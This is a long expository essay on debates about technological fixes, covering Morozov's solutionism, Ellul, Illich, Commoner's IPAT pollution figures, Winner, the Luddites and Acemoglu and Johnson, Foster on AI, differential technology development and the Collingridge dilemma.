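### From bad ideas to markets

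Morozov later became more interested in who profits from how a problem is described. He had already told Schüll that he objected to apps that regulate citizens when laws could regulate industries instead. For example, food companies that print calorie counts on their products may feel excused from cutting the sugar.

Schüll then asked Morozov about the safe with a timer that he had bought for himself. He locked his phone and internet cable in it when he wanted to write, along with the screwdrivers he might have used to open it. This saved him from resisting his email every half hour. Weinberg defended the intrauterine device on the same grounds, that one decision replaces many. Morozov conceded that the safe was "a really neoliberal kind of approach", because it solved his problem privately and did nothing about the companies that caused it. He defended it by saying that he used the time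 to write against solutions like his safe.

Two years later, in *The Taming of Tech Criticism*, Morozov (2015) called American technology criticism, including his own, "inevitably conservative". He thought that critics who blame confused ideas about technology end up taking the market for granted. Nicholas Carr, for instance, had compared self-driving cars with ordinary ones and left out public transport. Morozov also reconsidered his earlier criticism of a rubbish bin that posts photographs of its contents to Facebook. He had read it as an experiment in getting friends to police each other, but its inventors might just have wanted a European Union subsidy. He now wrote that critics must show that people have confused ideas and never just assume it. Carr answered, in Rough Type's *Evgeny Morozov has a litmus test for technology critics*, that Morozov now recognised only criticism that shared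 his own ideology.

By 2020 Morozov had made profit part of the definition of solutionism, calling it "digital neoliberalism". Neoliberalism here means leaving to markets what governments might otherwise do. On this account, solutionists can't imagine remedies that would challenge the power of companies or make governments take responsibility for public welfare. Sætra and Selinger find this odd, because earlier writers used the word solutionism for radical reform and contrasted it with conservatism. The Dutch app fits Morozov's definition only partly. A government commissioned it and gave it to the public, but Google and Apple decided what it could do.

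In *Can AI Break Out of Panglossian Neoliberalism?*, Morozov (2024) wrote that "techno-solutionism" no longer captures how firmly large technology companies limit what people can imagine. His new term, "Panglossian neoliberalism", refers to Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that this is the best of all possible worlds. Morozov cites Andreessen's manifesto as the essence of this belief, but only the "neoliberalism" half of the label fits. Andreessen thinks markets are the best way to organise a technological economy, but he also complains that bad ideas have been holding society back for sixty years.

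### How to tell whether a description is wrong

Critics can raise Morozov's objection even after a technology has worked. Enclosed streetcars stopped passengers from riding on dangerous platforms, but a critic could still say that the real problem was too few streetcars. If critics may redefine the problem after every success, no evidence could count against them, just as none can count against Andreessen's claim while he sets no date for the solutions.

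In the Dutch case, the government had recorded its aim and a target before the app existed, so Siffels and Sharon could compare these with what it later measured and check whether the tracers were still overworked. To show fairly that someone has misdescribed a problem, a critic needs records like these or evidence from the people who have the problem.

How good a remedy looks also depends on what people compare it with. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, studied an AI translator that lets people in an Ohio city text the emergency number, 911, in 55 languages. The software company's representative told them it was meant to shorten response times for people with limited English, but nobody was measuring whether it did. They argue that press coverage tends to compare such tools with no language help. But the city already provided human interpreters for voice calls,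 and the 911 centre used them for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024.

Two of Downing's colleagues tried the translator in September 2025. The Arabic speaker had trouble because the translator was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. The Nepali speaker had trouble because it recognised only the Devanagari script, while most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters. Two testers can't establish an error rate, but they did show that the number of languages a translator supports is a poor measure of whether people can get help. However, someone hiding from an attacker may be unable to speak to an interpreter, and for that person a flawed translator may be much better than a service that reads only English.

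A tool can affect the data used to judge it. LSE's *book review to save everything click here* (2013) considers predictive policing one of Morozov's best subjects. In predictive policing, software uses crime data to decide where to send officers. Officers tend to record more crime where they patrol more, so the software's predictions can seem to come true even if crime is no higher there. A survey asking residents whether they have been victims of crime would be a better check because its results do not depend on where the police went.

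Evidence of this kind can show that a remedy missed its stated aim, but it can't settle whether politics ought to be efficient or whether drivers should be able to leave their unused parking time to a stranger. Those are choices about values, and the people who will live with the result can make them only if someone tells them there is a choice.

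## The view that technological progress causes global crises

Morozov asks whether solutionists have described a problem correctly. Other critics accept that pollution and climate change are real problems and blame technological progress for them. The strongest version of their view is that a technology does damage even when it works as intended and people use it properly, and that technical fixes cause further damage. If so, solving technology's problems with more technology, as Andreessen promises to do, would keep creating new ones.

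### Ellul's kitchen sink

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made an uncompromising version of this argument in *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954. He wrote about technique, meaning every method that people have developed for the sake of efficiency, including office organisation and propaganda as well as machines. Ellul (1964) calls it "vanity" to pretend that anyone can check or guide the growth of technique.

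He gave two reasons why technique grows by its own logic. The first is that inventors can combine techniques. The internal-combustion engine made both the car and the submarine possible, and the more techniques there are, the more combinations inventors can try. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190.

The second reason is that technique creates problems that only more technique can solve. Ellul's example is the kitchen unit that grinds up food waste and washes it down the sink. It makes housework easier, but even when used as intended it pollutes the rivers, and cities then have to purify the water before anyone can drink it. Bacteria can break the waste down if they have enough oxygen, so engineers next have to find a way to put oxygen into rivers.

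Ellul rejected the idea that technology is neutral and that any harm comes from how people use it. He wrote that killing a neighbour with a car is a crime, not a use of the car, and he was interested in the effects of normal use. He criticised the American writer Lewis Mumford for admiring the printing press while deploring the newspapers it produced. Ellul considered the vulgar newspaper itself a technique, which reconciled people to lives organised around machines, and he thought a high-minded paper would have had no readers.

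The argument holds only if each step is necessary, and the kitchen example shows that a step may not be. A city can forbid the units, as New York did in most of its area until 1997. In 1972 the American biologist Barry Commoner listed several industries where public opposition had recently held back innovation, including insecticides, nuclear power and supersonic aviation. Ellul had already answered such cases by saying that his law applied to technique as a whole and not to any particular technique, but this means that no abandoned technology can ever count as evidence against it.

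Ellul also took seriously some forecasts for the year 2000 that American and Russian scientists had given a French weekly in 1960. They expected commonplace trips to the moon, entirely synthetic food and government bans on natural reproduction. None of this happened, in the last case at least partly because people did not want it.

A weaker version of his claim is more convincing. Once thousands of households have bought the units and the city has built its sewers to suit them, treating the water is easier than removing the units. People could have chosen differently at the start, but each choice makes some later ones harder.

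### Illich and the 1,600 hours

Ivan Illich, one of the predecessors Morozov names, argued that a technology can defeat its own purpose once people use enough of it, an effect he later called counterproductivity. His best-known example is the car. In *Energy and Equity*, Illich (1973) estimated that the typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car, including driving, sitting in traffic, parking, and working to pay for the car, petrol, insurance, tolls, taxes and fines. The man travelled 7,500 miles for those hours, or 4.7 miles per hour. Illich wrote that people in countries without a transport industry moved about as fast on foot and spent 3 to 8% of their society's time on getting around, compared with 28% in the United States.

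Illich did not break down the 1,600 hours, and the figure looks too high. Driving 7,500 miles at an average of 25 miles an hour takes 300 hours. If parking and delays take another 100, the remaining 1,200 hours must be paid work, more than half of a full-time year. A driver who spent a fifth of his pay on the car would work about 400 hours for it, bringing his total to 800 hours and his speed to a little over nine miles an hour. That is twice Illich's result, but still no faster than a bicycle.

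Illich also argued that fast vehicles rearrange a society until people cannot manage without them. Motorways cut between neighbours, and doctors stop visiting because patients can drive to the hospital, so someone without a car ends up worse off than before cars existed. He called this a "radical monopoly" because it shuts out walking, whereas an ordinary monopoly shuts out only rival firms. He thought it began wherever some form of transport went faster than about 15 miles an hour. He had little evidence for that number, and he admitted that researchers had hardly studied how vehicles affect the way people spend their time.

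Clean energy would not solve the problem Illich describes. Electric cars leave suburbs and commutes unchanged, which is why Sætra and Selinger class them as a technological fix. For Illich, the suburbs and commutes were themselves the damage. But some of the distances people drive existed before cars did. Illich's account fits a shop that moved to the edge of town better than it fits a village fifty miles from the nearest surgeon.

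### Side effects that nobody can undo

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas observed that older ethics dealt mostly with people who lived near one another at the same time, because nobody could do much harm to anyone else. Modern technology can change the climate for people who are not yet born, its effects build up, and some may be irreversible. Jonas therefore proposed a new duty to act only in ways compatible with the survival of genuine human life. Where a technology might threaten that survival, he thought people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one.

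Deutsch expects people to correct their mistakes, and he replies to critics of progress that new problems can be better than the old ones. Jonas worried about a mistake that would leave nobody able to correct it. Jonas's rule is clearest when the choice is between a catastrophe and the loss of a benefit, and it helps less when both choices come with a bad forecast. Crookes, for example, expected hunger without artificial fertiliser, but a critic with perfect foresight could have warned him about polluted rivers and about the explosives Germany would make with the same process in the First World War.

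Michael and Joyce Huesemann argue in *Techno-Fix* (2011) that technology's harmful side effects are unavoidable in principle. They draw partly on the second law of thermodynamics, under which making order in one place, for example by refining ore into metal, creates more disorder elsewhere as heat and waste. They also argue that living things depend on one another in too many ways for anyone to predict all the results of a change.

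In The Guardian's *Why does technology create new problems for each one it solves?* (2025), the physicist Mark Buchanan gives a related explanation, which he takes from the anthropologist Sander van der Leeuw. People solve a problem by building a simplified model of part of the world and acting on that model. The solution often works, but it also affects whatever the model left out. Better fishing gear fed more people but wiped out fish stocks, and the chemicals used to make non-stick pans have spread through the environment.

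Buchanan applies this to Andreessen's hope that everyone on Earth might use 1,000 times as much energy as people in rich countries do now. He says the planet would then warm about 30 times faster than it does today. A rough calculation supports him. People in rich countries each use roughly five kilowatts. If eight billion people used 1,000 times that, they would release about 80 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, about a third of what the planet absorbs from the sun. Clean energy would not prevent this, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. To avoid the warming, people would have to move the machines into space or block much of the sunlight.

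The physical argument proves that every technology has side effects, but not that they are large. A wind turbine and a coal-fired power station both obey the second law of thermodynamics, but the turbine harms the climate far less. Buchanan does not want to stop technological development, but he asks developers to look for problems in advance and governments to regulate them so that there is time to correct mistakes.

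### Commoner's figures

Commoner tried to measure how much of the damage was due to technology. His 1972 article *The environmental cost of economic growth* reports that emissions of many American pollutants had risen by 200 to 2,000% since 1946, while the population had grown by about 42%. Americans were not eating much more or buying many more clothes per person, but manufacturers had replaced soap with detergents and cotton with synthetic fibres, freight had moved from trains to lorries, and brewers had replaced returnable bottles with throwaway ones.

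To separate the causes, Commoner wrote pollution as a product of three factors:

pollution = population × (goods ÷ population) × (pollution ÷ goods)

Population and goods cancel out, so the equation is true by definition. The second factor is affluence, or consumption per person. The third is pollution per unit of goods, which Commoner took to reflect technology.

Between 1949 and 1968, for example, American use of nitrogen fertiliser rose from 0.91 million tons to 6.84 million, a factor of about 7.5. That is the product of three increases. The population grew by a factor of 1.34, crop production per person by a factor of 1.11, and the fertiliser used for each unit of crops by a factor of 5.05, from about 11,000 tons to 57,000.

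Commoner did the same for five other pollutants. The last column below gives technology's share of each increase. Because the factors multiply, their percentage increases do not add up to the total, so the shares are calculated from logarithms, which do.

| Pollutant | Years | Population | Goods per person | Pollutant per unit of goods | Total | Technology's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser nitrogen | 1949–68 | 1.34 | 1.11 | 5.05 | 7.5 | 80% |
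| Synthetic pesticides | 1950–67 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 2.68 | 3.7 | 76% |
| Detergent phosphorus | 1946–68 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 13.70 | 19.5 | 88% |
| Beer bottles | 1950–67 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 5.08 | 7.0 | 84% |
| Nitrogen oxides from cars | 1946–67 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.58 | 7.3 | 48% |
| Lead from petrol | 1946–67 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.83 | 5.2 | 37% |

These shares agree closely with Commoner's own, which ranged from 40 to 90%. Technology accounts for most of the increase in the first four cases. For the two car pollutants, growth in driving matters about as much as technology, and Commoner tried to attribute that growth to technology too. He suggested that people drove more because they had moved to suburbs without railways, a change he called a kind of technological transformation.

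Commoner acknowledged that the figures measure emissions rather than harm, but he had some evidence that the emissions mattered. Lead in layers of glacier ice had risen about as much as he estimated lead from petrol had. In the spring of 1970 the drinking water of Decatur, Illinois, came close to the legal limit for nitrate, and his team traced at least 60% of the nitrate to fertiliser. Farmers were also getting less benefit from added fertiliser. Between 1962 and 1968 they doubled the nitrogen they put on Illinois maize, but the yield rose by only 10 to 15%.

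### The quarrel with Ehrlich and Holdren

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist famous for warning of overpopulation, and John Holdren, then a young physicist, thought that Commoner was misleading the public. In *A brief history of "IPAT"*, written in 1993, Holdren (2018) says that Commoner often blamed technology for 95% of environmental problems. None of the six cases in Commoner's 1972 article supports a figure that high. Holdren, who was not a neutral observer, also accuses him of using data selectively and making arithmetic errors.

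Ehrlich and Holdren rewrote Commoner's equation in the form that became standard, impact = population × affluence × technology, or I = P × A × T. They used it to show that a harmful change in technology does more damage in a large, rich society than in a small, poor one. Commoner's fertiliser figures illustrate this. If farmers had adopted the methods of 1968 but population and diet had stayed as they were in 1949, the country would have used about 4.6 million tons of nitrogen instead of 6.84 million. Growth in population and in crops per person, which looks minor in the table, added over two million tons, more than twice the entire use in 1949.

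Ehrlich and Holdren (1971), in *Impact of Population Growth*, had already argued that the factors affect one another. A lake may be able to break down the raw sewage of 500 people but not of 505. Cleaning up also becomes more expensive as standards rise. Ordinary sewage treatment in a large plant cost about 8 cents per thousand gallons, while treating the water until it was fit to drink cost 34. If the population doubles and total pollution must not rise, each person's pollution has to be halved. They thought this would typically double the cost per person and so quadruple the total cost.

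A weakness of Commoner's method is that its formula attributes extra fertiliser to technology even when a growing population forces farmers to use more on each field. But population growth does not seem to have forced farmers to do so in the United States, where they harvested less land in 1968 than in 1949. They had land to spare and used fertiliser in place of it.

Commoner and Holdren were each partly right because they were answering different questions. Commoner's figures support his claim that changes in production explain most of the rise in several pollutants after the Second World War. They do not support his conclusion that population and affluence matter little, because the amount of pollution depends on population, affluence and production methods together. Holdren was right on this second point, but wrong to insist that only his side was right.

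### One cause or many

Ecological economists and sociologists later questioned whether the T in the formula measures technology. Goff (2025) explains that T is a residual, obtained by dividing impact by population and affluence, so it contains everything else that affects pollution, including laws, prices, habits and geography. The sociologists Thomas Dietz and Eugene Rosa made this criticism in 1994 and proposed measuring technology independently.

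In Commoner's beer bottle example, Americans drank only 5% more beer per person in 1967 than in 1950 but used five times as many bottles per gallon. The formula counts that increase as an effect of technology. But a throwaway bottle is no more advanced than a returnable one, and the main change was in how brewers and shops did business. Detergents are a better case of a new technology causing a new problem, since they contained phosphate and soap did not.

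Commoner provided the best measurements in favour of this view, but he denied that technology was harmful as such. He pointed out that industry loses very little of the gold it handles, because gold is valuable, but had scattered most of its mercury. "Given adequate technology—and motivation", he wrote, people could be equally careful with mercury. He also thought that firms had chosen which innovations to adopt based on profit, an explanation that blames capitalism rather than technology.

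The formula can also support optimism about technology. *The IPAT Equation and Its Variants* (Chertow, 2000) traces how environmentalists who had used it to find the most damaging factor later became more willing to see technology as part of the answer. Technology is the only one of the three factors that can fall to zero without anyone dying or becoming poor. The United States phased leaded petrol out of ordinary cars by 1996, which took a law as well as a substitute. Lead emissions from cars almost disappeared, although there were far more Americans than in 1967 and they drove more. Holdren and Ehrlich (1974) did not expect such successes to continue forever, and listed the belief that science can sustain rapid growth in resource use among the dangerous misconceptions of their era.

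### Crises older than industry

In *A Short History of Progress* (2004), the Canadian writer Ronald Wright collected several examples of technological progress causing crises before the Industrial Revolution. He calls them progress traps, in which a series of successful innovations leads to a problem that the society can no longer solve. In his view, hunters made progress when they learned to kill two mammoths instead of one, but too much progress when they learned to drive a whole herd over a cliff.

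His example of a farming society is ancient Sumer, in what is now southern Iraq. Irrigation made its cities possible, but the water left salt in the soil as it evaporated. Farmers switched from wheat to barley, which tolerates salt better, but eventually the barley failed too. By then the cities had grown too large to live without irrigation. Some historians doubt that salt did this much harm, but the mechanism is plausible and clearer than Ellul's. People can fall into a trap without losing control of technology if they come to depend on something whose harms appear only later.

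Artificial fertiliser is the obvious modern candidate for a trap in Wright's sense. It is the main case study in *Development in Progress* (2024), an essay by the Consilience Project, a group that studies threats to civilisation. The essay argues that pursuing progress often harms whatever people leave out of their definition of it. Fertiliser increased the amount of food, and so the number of people, but nobody counted the harm to health and to the wider living world. The world cannot simply stop using fertiliser now, but farmers could waste much less of it, so it is too early to call it a trap.

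Other old disasters fit the view badly. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. Merchant ships helped spread it, but humans did not create the bacterium that caused it. Droughts ruined harvests long before anyone burned coal. Technology has also ended great harms. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century before a vaccination campaign eradicated it. Listing only the side effects of progress therefore cannot show that it does more harm than good. The more careful critics recognise this. In another essay, the Consilience Project grants that technology has raised living standards almost everywhere in the industrial world, and it directs much of its criticism at the markets that steer innovation.

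Wright's best reply is that other societies carried on elsewhere when Sumer declined, but a trap that closed on the whole world would leave nobody outside it. Writers who share this fear often cite the planetary boundaries, limits that the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström and his colleagues proposed in 2009 for nine processes that keep the Earth stable. The *Planetary Health Check* (2025), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, found that humanity had crossed seven of the nine. They cover climate change, the loss of living nature, land use, fresh water, the flow of nitrogen and phosphorus, synthetic chemicals and plastics, and ocean acidity, which was first counted as crossed that year.

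MAHB's *IPAT, why?*, an article from a Stanford-based network that Ehrlich helped to found, blames the crossed boundaries on the world's failure to learn the lessons of the IPAT formula. The crossings are serious evidence about the state of the planet, but they don't show what caused it, and a boundary marks the edge of what scientists consider a safe zone, not the point of collapse. Several of the crossed boundaries have a lot to do with farming, where new chemicals, a growing population and a taste for meat all play a part. One of the two uncrossed boundaries is for the ozone layer. Refrigerants that chemists had introduced as safe replacements for poisonous ones were destroying the layer until a treaty made companies replace them again.

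### Remedies

Ellul offers no solution, as the jacket of his American edition says. Proposing one would be awkward for him, because a proposal to steer technology assumes that someone can steer it. Ashcroft has the same difficulty in *Techno-optimists will doom us all*. She uses Ellul and other Cold War theorists to argue against Andreessen and describes technology as a force that people do not entirely control, but she also calls on readers to reassert that all technology is political. These positions are compatible only if the lack of control is partial, which is a much weaker claim than Ellul's.

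Illich wanted legal limits on energy use and speed, with speed capped at about the pace of a bicycle and each community deciding the details politically. He believed this would make people more equal and less hurried. But a general limit of 15 miles an hour would slow down ambulances, trains and food deliveries, and he did not work out the consequences. Jonas and Wright call for caution and for leaders who think about the distant future. The Huesemanns want engineers to design for sustainability from the start. *Our Ugly Magnificence*, an October 2023 reply to Andreessen on the blog Do the Math, calls for a change of outlook because it traces the crisis to a belief in human supremacy over the rest of life.

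Commoner's programme was the most practical. In Resources' *Ecology and Technology* he proposed redoing much of the technological change since 1946, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Natural materials would replace synthetic ones, and pipelines would carry sterilised sewage from cities back to the fields. He was wrong to think the pipelines would remove the need for nitrogen fertiliser. A person excretes about six kilograms of nitrogen a year, so 200 million Americans would have supplied some 1.2 million tons, less than a fifth of what farmers used in 1968. Manure from cattle feedlots, which by Commoner's account produced more waste than all the country's cities, could have supplied much more.

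He also wanted farmers to cultivate more land at lower yields, which would have cut the nitrogen in rivers. The ecomodernists want high yields on less land, so that forests can grow back. Each plan reduces one kind of damage but increases another, and the formula cannot be used to choose between them because it handles one pollutant at a time.

The formula also does not identify who makes such choices. Commoner's table, for example, shows that Americans used five times as many bottles for each gallon of beer, but not who at the breweries decided to stop taking the old ones back. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows had found the formula sensible until she heard Patricia Hynes complain on a panel that it contained no "identifiable actors". Meadows reluctantly agreed that it was "politically naive".

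## The view that the question is who directs technology

A fourth group of writers begins with the actors that Patricia Hynes complained were missing from the IPAT formula. These writers blame the people and institutions that decide which technologies to build, who owns them and how others have to live with them, rather than technology itself or a shortage of it.

### Winner's bridges and tomatoes

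In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that building something can settle a political question as firmly as passing a law. He also argued that a few technologies need a particular form of authority to work. For example, a country that owns atomic bombs has to keep them under a strict chain of command, even if it is otherwise democratic.

His most famous example is about 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York. Robert Moses, the official who built them, supposedly made them too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who seldom had cars, away from the beaches. If so, the bridges went on excluding them without any written rule that voters could repeal.

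Bernward Joerges's *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) traced the story to two interviews in a 1974 biography of Moses. Joerges found that parkways across the United States already barred buses and lorries, so Moses didn't need low bridges to keep them out. People could also reach Long Island by railway and ordinary roads. Moses did veto a railway branch to Jones Beach, and in 1951 he admitted that an 80-cent fare was keeping low-income families away. The fare and the missing railway line probably excluded more people than the bridges did.

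One of Winner's better examples is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s, along with tomatoes tough enough to survive it. The machine cut costs by several dollars a ton, but only large farms could afford one. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and Winner cites an estimate that 32,000 jobs had gone by the late 1970s. Growers had another reason to buy the machine, since a programme that brought in Mexican farmworkers ended in 1964. Winner argued that a public university had chosen research that suited large farms without asking the others, though he did not think anyone had plotted against small farmers.

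### The weavers and the Luddites

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson turned this concern with choice into a theory of who gains from new machines, which they set out in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), they applied it to English cotton workers and rejected what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the assumption that higher productivity always raises wages in the end.

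Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages may not rise with output per worker, because an employer deciding whether to hire looks at what one more worker would add, and that can fall even as output per worker rises. Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day, and the owner replaces them with machines that two people can run to make 200 yards. Output per worker has risen from 10 yards to 100, but a third person would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to pay more. Wages rise if the cheaper product creates enough work elsewhere, or if new technology gives people new tasks. Even then, Acemoglu and Johnson argue, workers may get little unless they can bargain and vote.

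Mechanized spinning benefited workers at first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. The cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, which people still did by hand at home, and many former spinners took it up. Then factory owners adopted power looms. The table shows the number of cotton workers and their weekly pay, in old pence (240 to the pound).

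| | Workers, 1806 | Weekly pay, 1806 | Workers, 1820 | Weekly pay, 1820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240d | 240,000 | 99d |
| Factory workers | 90,000 | 121d | 126,000 | 124d |
| Average for all | | 200d | | 108d |

Weavers' pay more than halved after allowing for prices. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 and only 103 pounds by the early 1820s. The committee was responding to weavers' petitions, so its witnesses had some reason to exaggerate, but people with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

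Power looms can't explain all of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Rates in Bolton began falling around 1800, when nearly all cotton weaving was still done by hand, and in 1820 factories employed only 11,000 weavers. Hand weaving was easy to learn, and another 56,000 people had taken it up since 1806, so overcrowding probably caused much of the early decline.

The weavers also had no legal means of defending their pay. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, and until 1824 the law forbade workers to join together to seek higher wages. In 1808 the House of Commons rejected a bill to give weavers a minimum wage. Some textile workers began breaking machines in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The Luddite risings began in 1811 among Nottinghamshire knitters, who had used knitting frames for generations. They attacked the frames of employers who cut pay, hired untrained workers or made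 shoddy stockings. In Lancashire the following year, crowds attacked mills that used power looms and burned one down. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence, the government sent in thousands of troops, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men.

The journalist Brian Merchant, in Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), sees the same struggle today, with employers using AI as leverage over their workers. Acemoglu and Johnson are less certain about AI. They think that companies could use it to give workers better information and new tasks, but that companies have so far used it mostly to automate work.

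In Britain, workers shared in the gains more widely after about 1850, when railways and heavy industry were creating new kinds of jobs while workers were gaining the vote and stronger unions. These changes overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate. Historians broadly agree that average real wages were rising steadily by the late 1830s, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867. This suggests that demand for labour could raise wages before workers had much political power. Historians also dispute the earlier record, with estimates of the rise in average real wages between 1770 and 1833 ranging from 8% to 40%. The case supports Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that higher productivity does not guarantee higher pay, but it is weaker evidence that workers gain only when they have political power.

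### Profit as the cause

Acemoglu and Johnson think that laws, unions and better choices of technology can make a market economy share its gains. Marxists doubt that this can last while private companies own the machines. The American sociologist John Bellamy Foster applies the Marxist argument to AI in *The Fetishism of AI*, Janata Weekly's reprint of his May 2026 essay in the socialist magazine Monthly Review.

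Foster starts from Karl Marx's idea that a machine contains knowledge that many people have built up over generations. Whoever owns the machine controls that knowledge and, in a capitalist economy, uses it for profit. Automation could give everyone shorter hours, but owners use the threat of unemployment to make those still employed work longer. Foster considers AI the extreme case, because companies train it on the recorded writing, images and behaviour of whole societies, and a handful of companies control it.

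He uses "fetishism" to mean treating AI as a power in its own right and forgetting the people who own it. He borrows from the researcher Kate Crawford. She thinks that people who expect AI to solve every problem and people who fear it as the greatest danger both make this mistake, and she would ask whom the systems serve.

Foster also argues that some remedies move damage elsewhere and cause new problems because they leave the economic system behind the damage unchanged. Nineteenth-century English farmers, for example, sent food to distant cities, where the nutrients it had taken from the soil ended up in sewage. Merchants imported bird droppings from Peru to restore the fields, and chemists later made artificial fertiliser, which now disturbs the planet's nitrogen cycle. Foster wants democratic control of technology and, eventually, socialism.

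Profit explains a good deal, including why Commoner's brewers gave up returnable bottles. But the Soviet planners who drained the Aral Sea were not working for private profit, and capitalist countries have removed lead from petrol. Foster sees some promise in China, which makes companies label deepfakes and register their algorithms, though he admits its factories also replace workers with robots. China also bans independent trade unions, so its workers lack the bargaining power that Acemoglu and Johnson consider essential.

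Others on the left are more hopeful about technology. Fontanella-Khan (2025), in *The left needs its own version of techno-optimism*, rejects both Andreessen's free-market optimism and "degrowth", the proposal to protect the environment by producing and consuming less. She asks whether governments will match the billions that private investors are putting into fusion energy, and whether the left should argue for this. She also writes that technology is neither good nor bad in itself. Winner would dispute this, since public ownership of the tomato harvester would not make it suitable for a small farm.

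### Choosing which technologies come first

Governments and funders that want to direct technology have to decide what to speed up. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. This rule is now usually called differential technology development. Bostrom thought that bans would not stop dangerous inventions for good, but that people might still change the order in which inventions appeared. In their conversation, Collier and Crawford both take the biologist Kevin Esvelt's work as a good example of this approach. His projects include security checks for machines that make DNA, monitoring sewage for new viruses, and ultraviolet light that kills germs.

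Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar proposal in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but doubts that profit alone will produce the right technologies. His "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, means speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools that help people spot false information. The "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic", because Buterin fears that an authority strong enough to suppress every dangerous invention would itself be dangerous.

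Some of these tools are harder to classify than others. An air filter is no use for starting an epidemic, but a program that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Protection is also hard to fund. Clean air in a railway station protects everyone who passes through, including those who paid nothing, so companies have little reason to provide it. Fire insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories because they bore the losses from fires, but no industry bears most of the cost of a pandemic.

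### The Collingridge dilemma

The main difficulty in steering technology is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

The power loom is a good example. In 1813 Britain had about 2,400 of them, few enough to tax or restrict. But a few years earlier they had been hardly faster than handlooms. The history of spinning was also reassuring, since workers who rioted against spinning machines in 1779 had soon found other work. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He changed his mind in print in 1821, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms.

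One reply to Collingridge is to hold a technology back until its developers have shown that it is safe. This works fairly well for medicines, because a trial on a few thousand people can reveal most of the harm. But a trial of a few thousand cars in 1900 would not have shown that cars would lead to the suburbs Illich complained about.

Collingridge's own answer was to have many separate decision-makers take small steps with flexible designs, so that they could limit the harm from mistakes, learn quickly and change course. This approach suits streetlights better than nuclear reactors, which are expensive to build and last for decades. It offers little protection against a new germ that could spread worldwide after one accident.

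People can also change a technology after industries have come to depend on it, as governments did when they removed lead from petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals from refrigerators. These are easier cases than suburbs or fertiliser because engineers could supply substitutes that let drivers and households live much as before.

Supporters of differential development reply that they can sometimes predict enough from what a device does, as with the air filter. Jason Crawford agrees that this is possible in some fields, but he hears more people praising the idea than working out what to do in particular cases. Without that work, he says, the idea easily turns into a general call to slow down or stop.

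Acemoglu and Johnson's argument suggests another reply, which is to listen to the people affected. The weavers knew without a forecast that their pay was falling, and they told Parliament so more than ten years before Ricardo changed his mind. But the spinners of 1779 were too pessimistic, so a protest is a reason to investigate but cannot settle the question alone. All these replies assume that people can at least partly steer technology, which Ellul denied.

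### Where the four views part

The four views differ on whether technical remedies have worked. Jason Crawford sees a long record of solved problems, while the Huesemanns expect each solution to do further damage. Morozov would ask whether the solution answered the original question, and Acemoglu and Johnson would ask who benefited.

Deutsch and Morozov also disagree about the risk of waiting for a technological fix. Deutsch trusts people to find new knowledge if they keep looking, but Morozov worries that a promised fix draws support away from harder reforms. The disagreement matters most for climate change, because emissions add to warming while people wait.

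Their explanations of why the belief spreads differ just as much. Optimists think people believe in technology because it has served them well. Foster suspects the belief spreads because it suits the owners of the machines, a view close to Morozov's "digital neoliberalism". Tech investors' campaign money gives this view some support. The historian Jason Resnikoff combines the two explanations in *Workers must challenge the narrative of tech progress*, published by Brave New Europe. He argues that employers took an existing faith in progress and used the word "automation" to make their own decisions look inevitable.

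Andreessen, Foster and Buterin also disagree about what AI will change. Andreessen expects AI to solve problems of every kind, including ones people have failed to solve. Foster expects AI's owners to use it as they used earlier machines, only on a larger scale. Buterin thinks the outcome depends on whether AI's defensive uses come first.

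## Have technical remedies worked?

In 2008 the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson published three rules for predicting which social problems a technology is likely to solve. They compared vaccination with teaching children to read. Researchers have long worked on both, but vaccines have cut disease dramatically, while no method of teaching reading has won lasting agreement or clearly improved results over a century.

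Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* gives three conditions under which a technology can be expected to succeed. The technology contains most of what causes the improvement, people can judge its effects by criteria that few of them dispute, and researchers already have a standard device or method to improve. A vaccine meets all three. The injection itself sets off the immune response, so it works in a badly run clinic as well as in a good one. Parents, doctors and insurers can see whether children still catch the disease, and researchers have been improving the same basic technique for more than two centuries. A reading lesson, however, depends on the teacher, the child and the school, so a method that succeeds in one place may fail in another.

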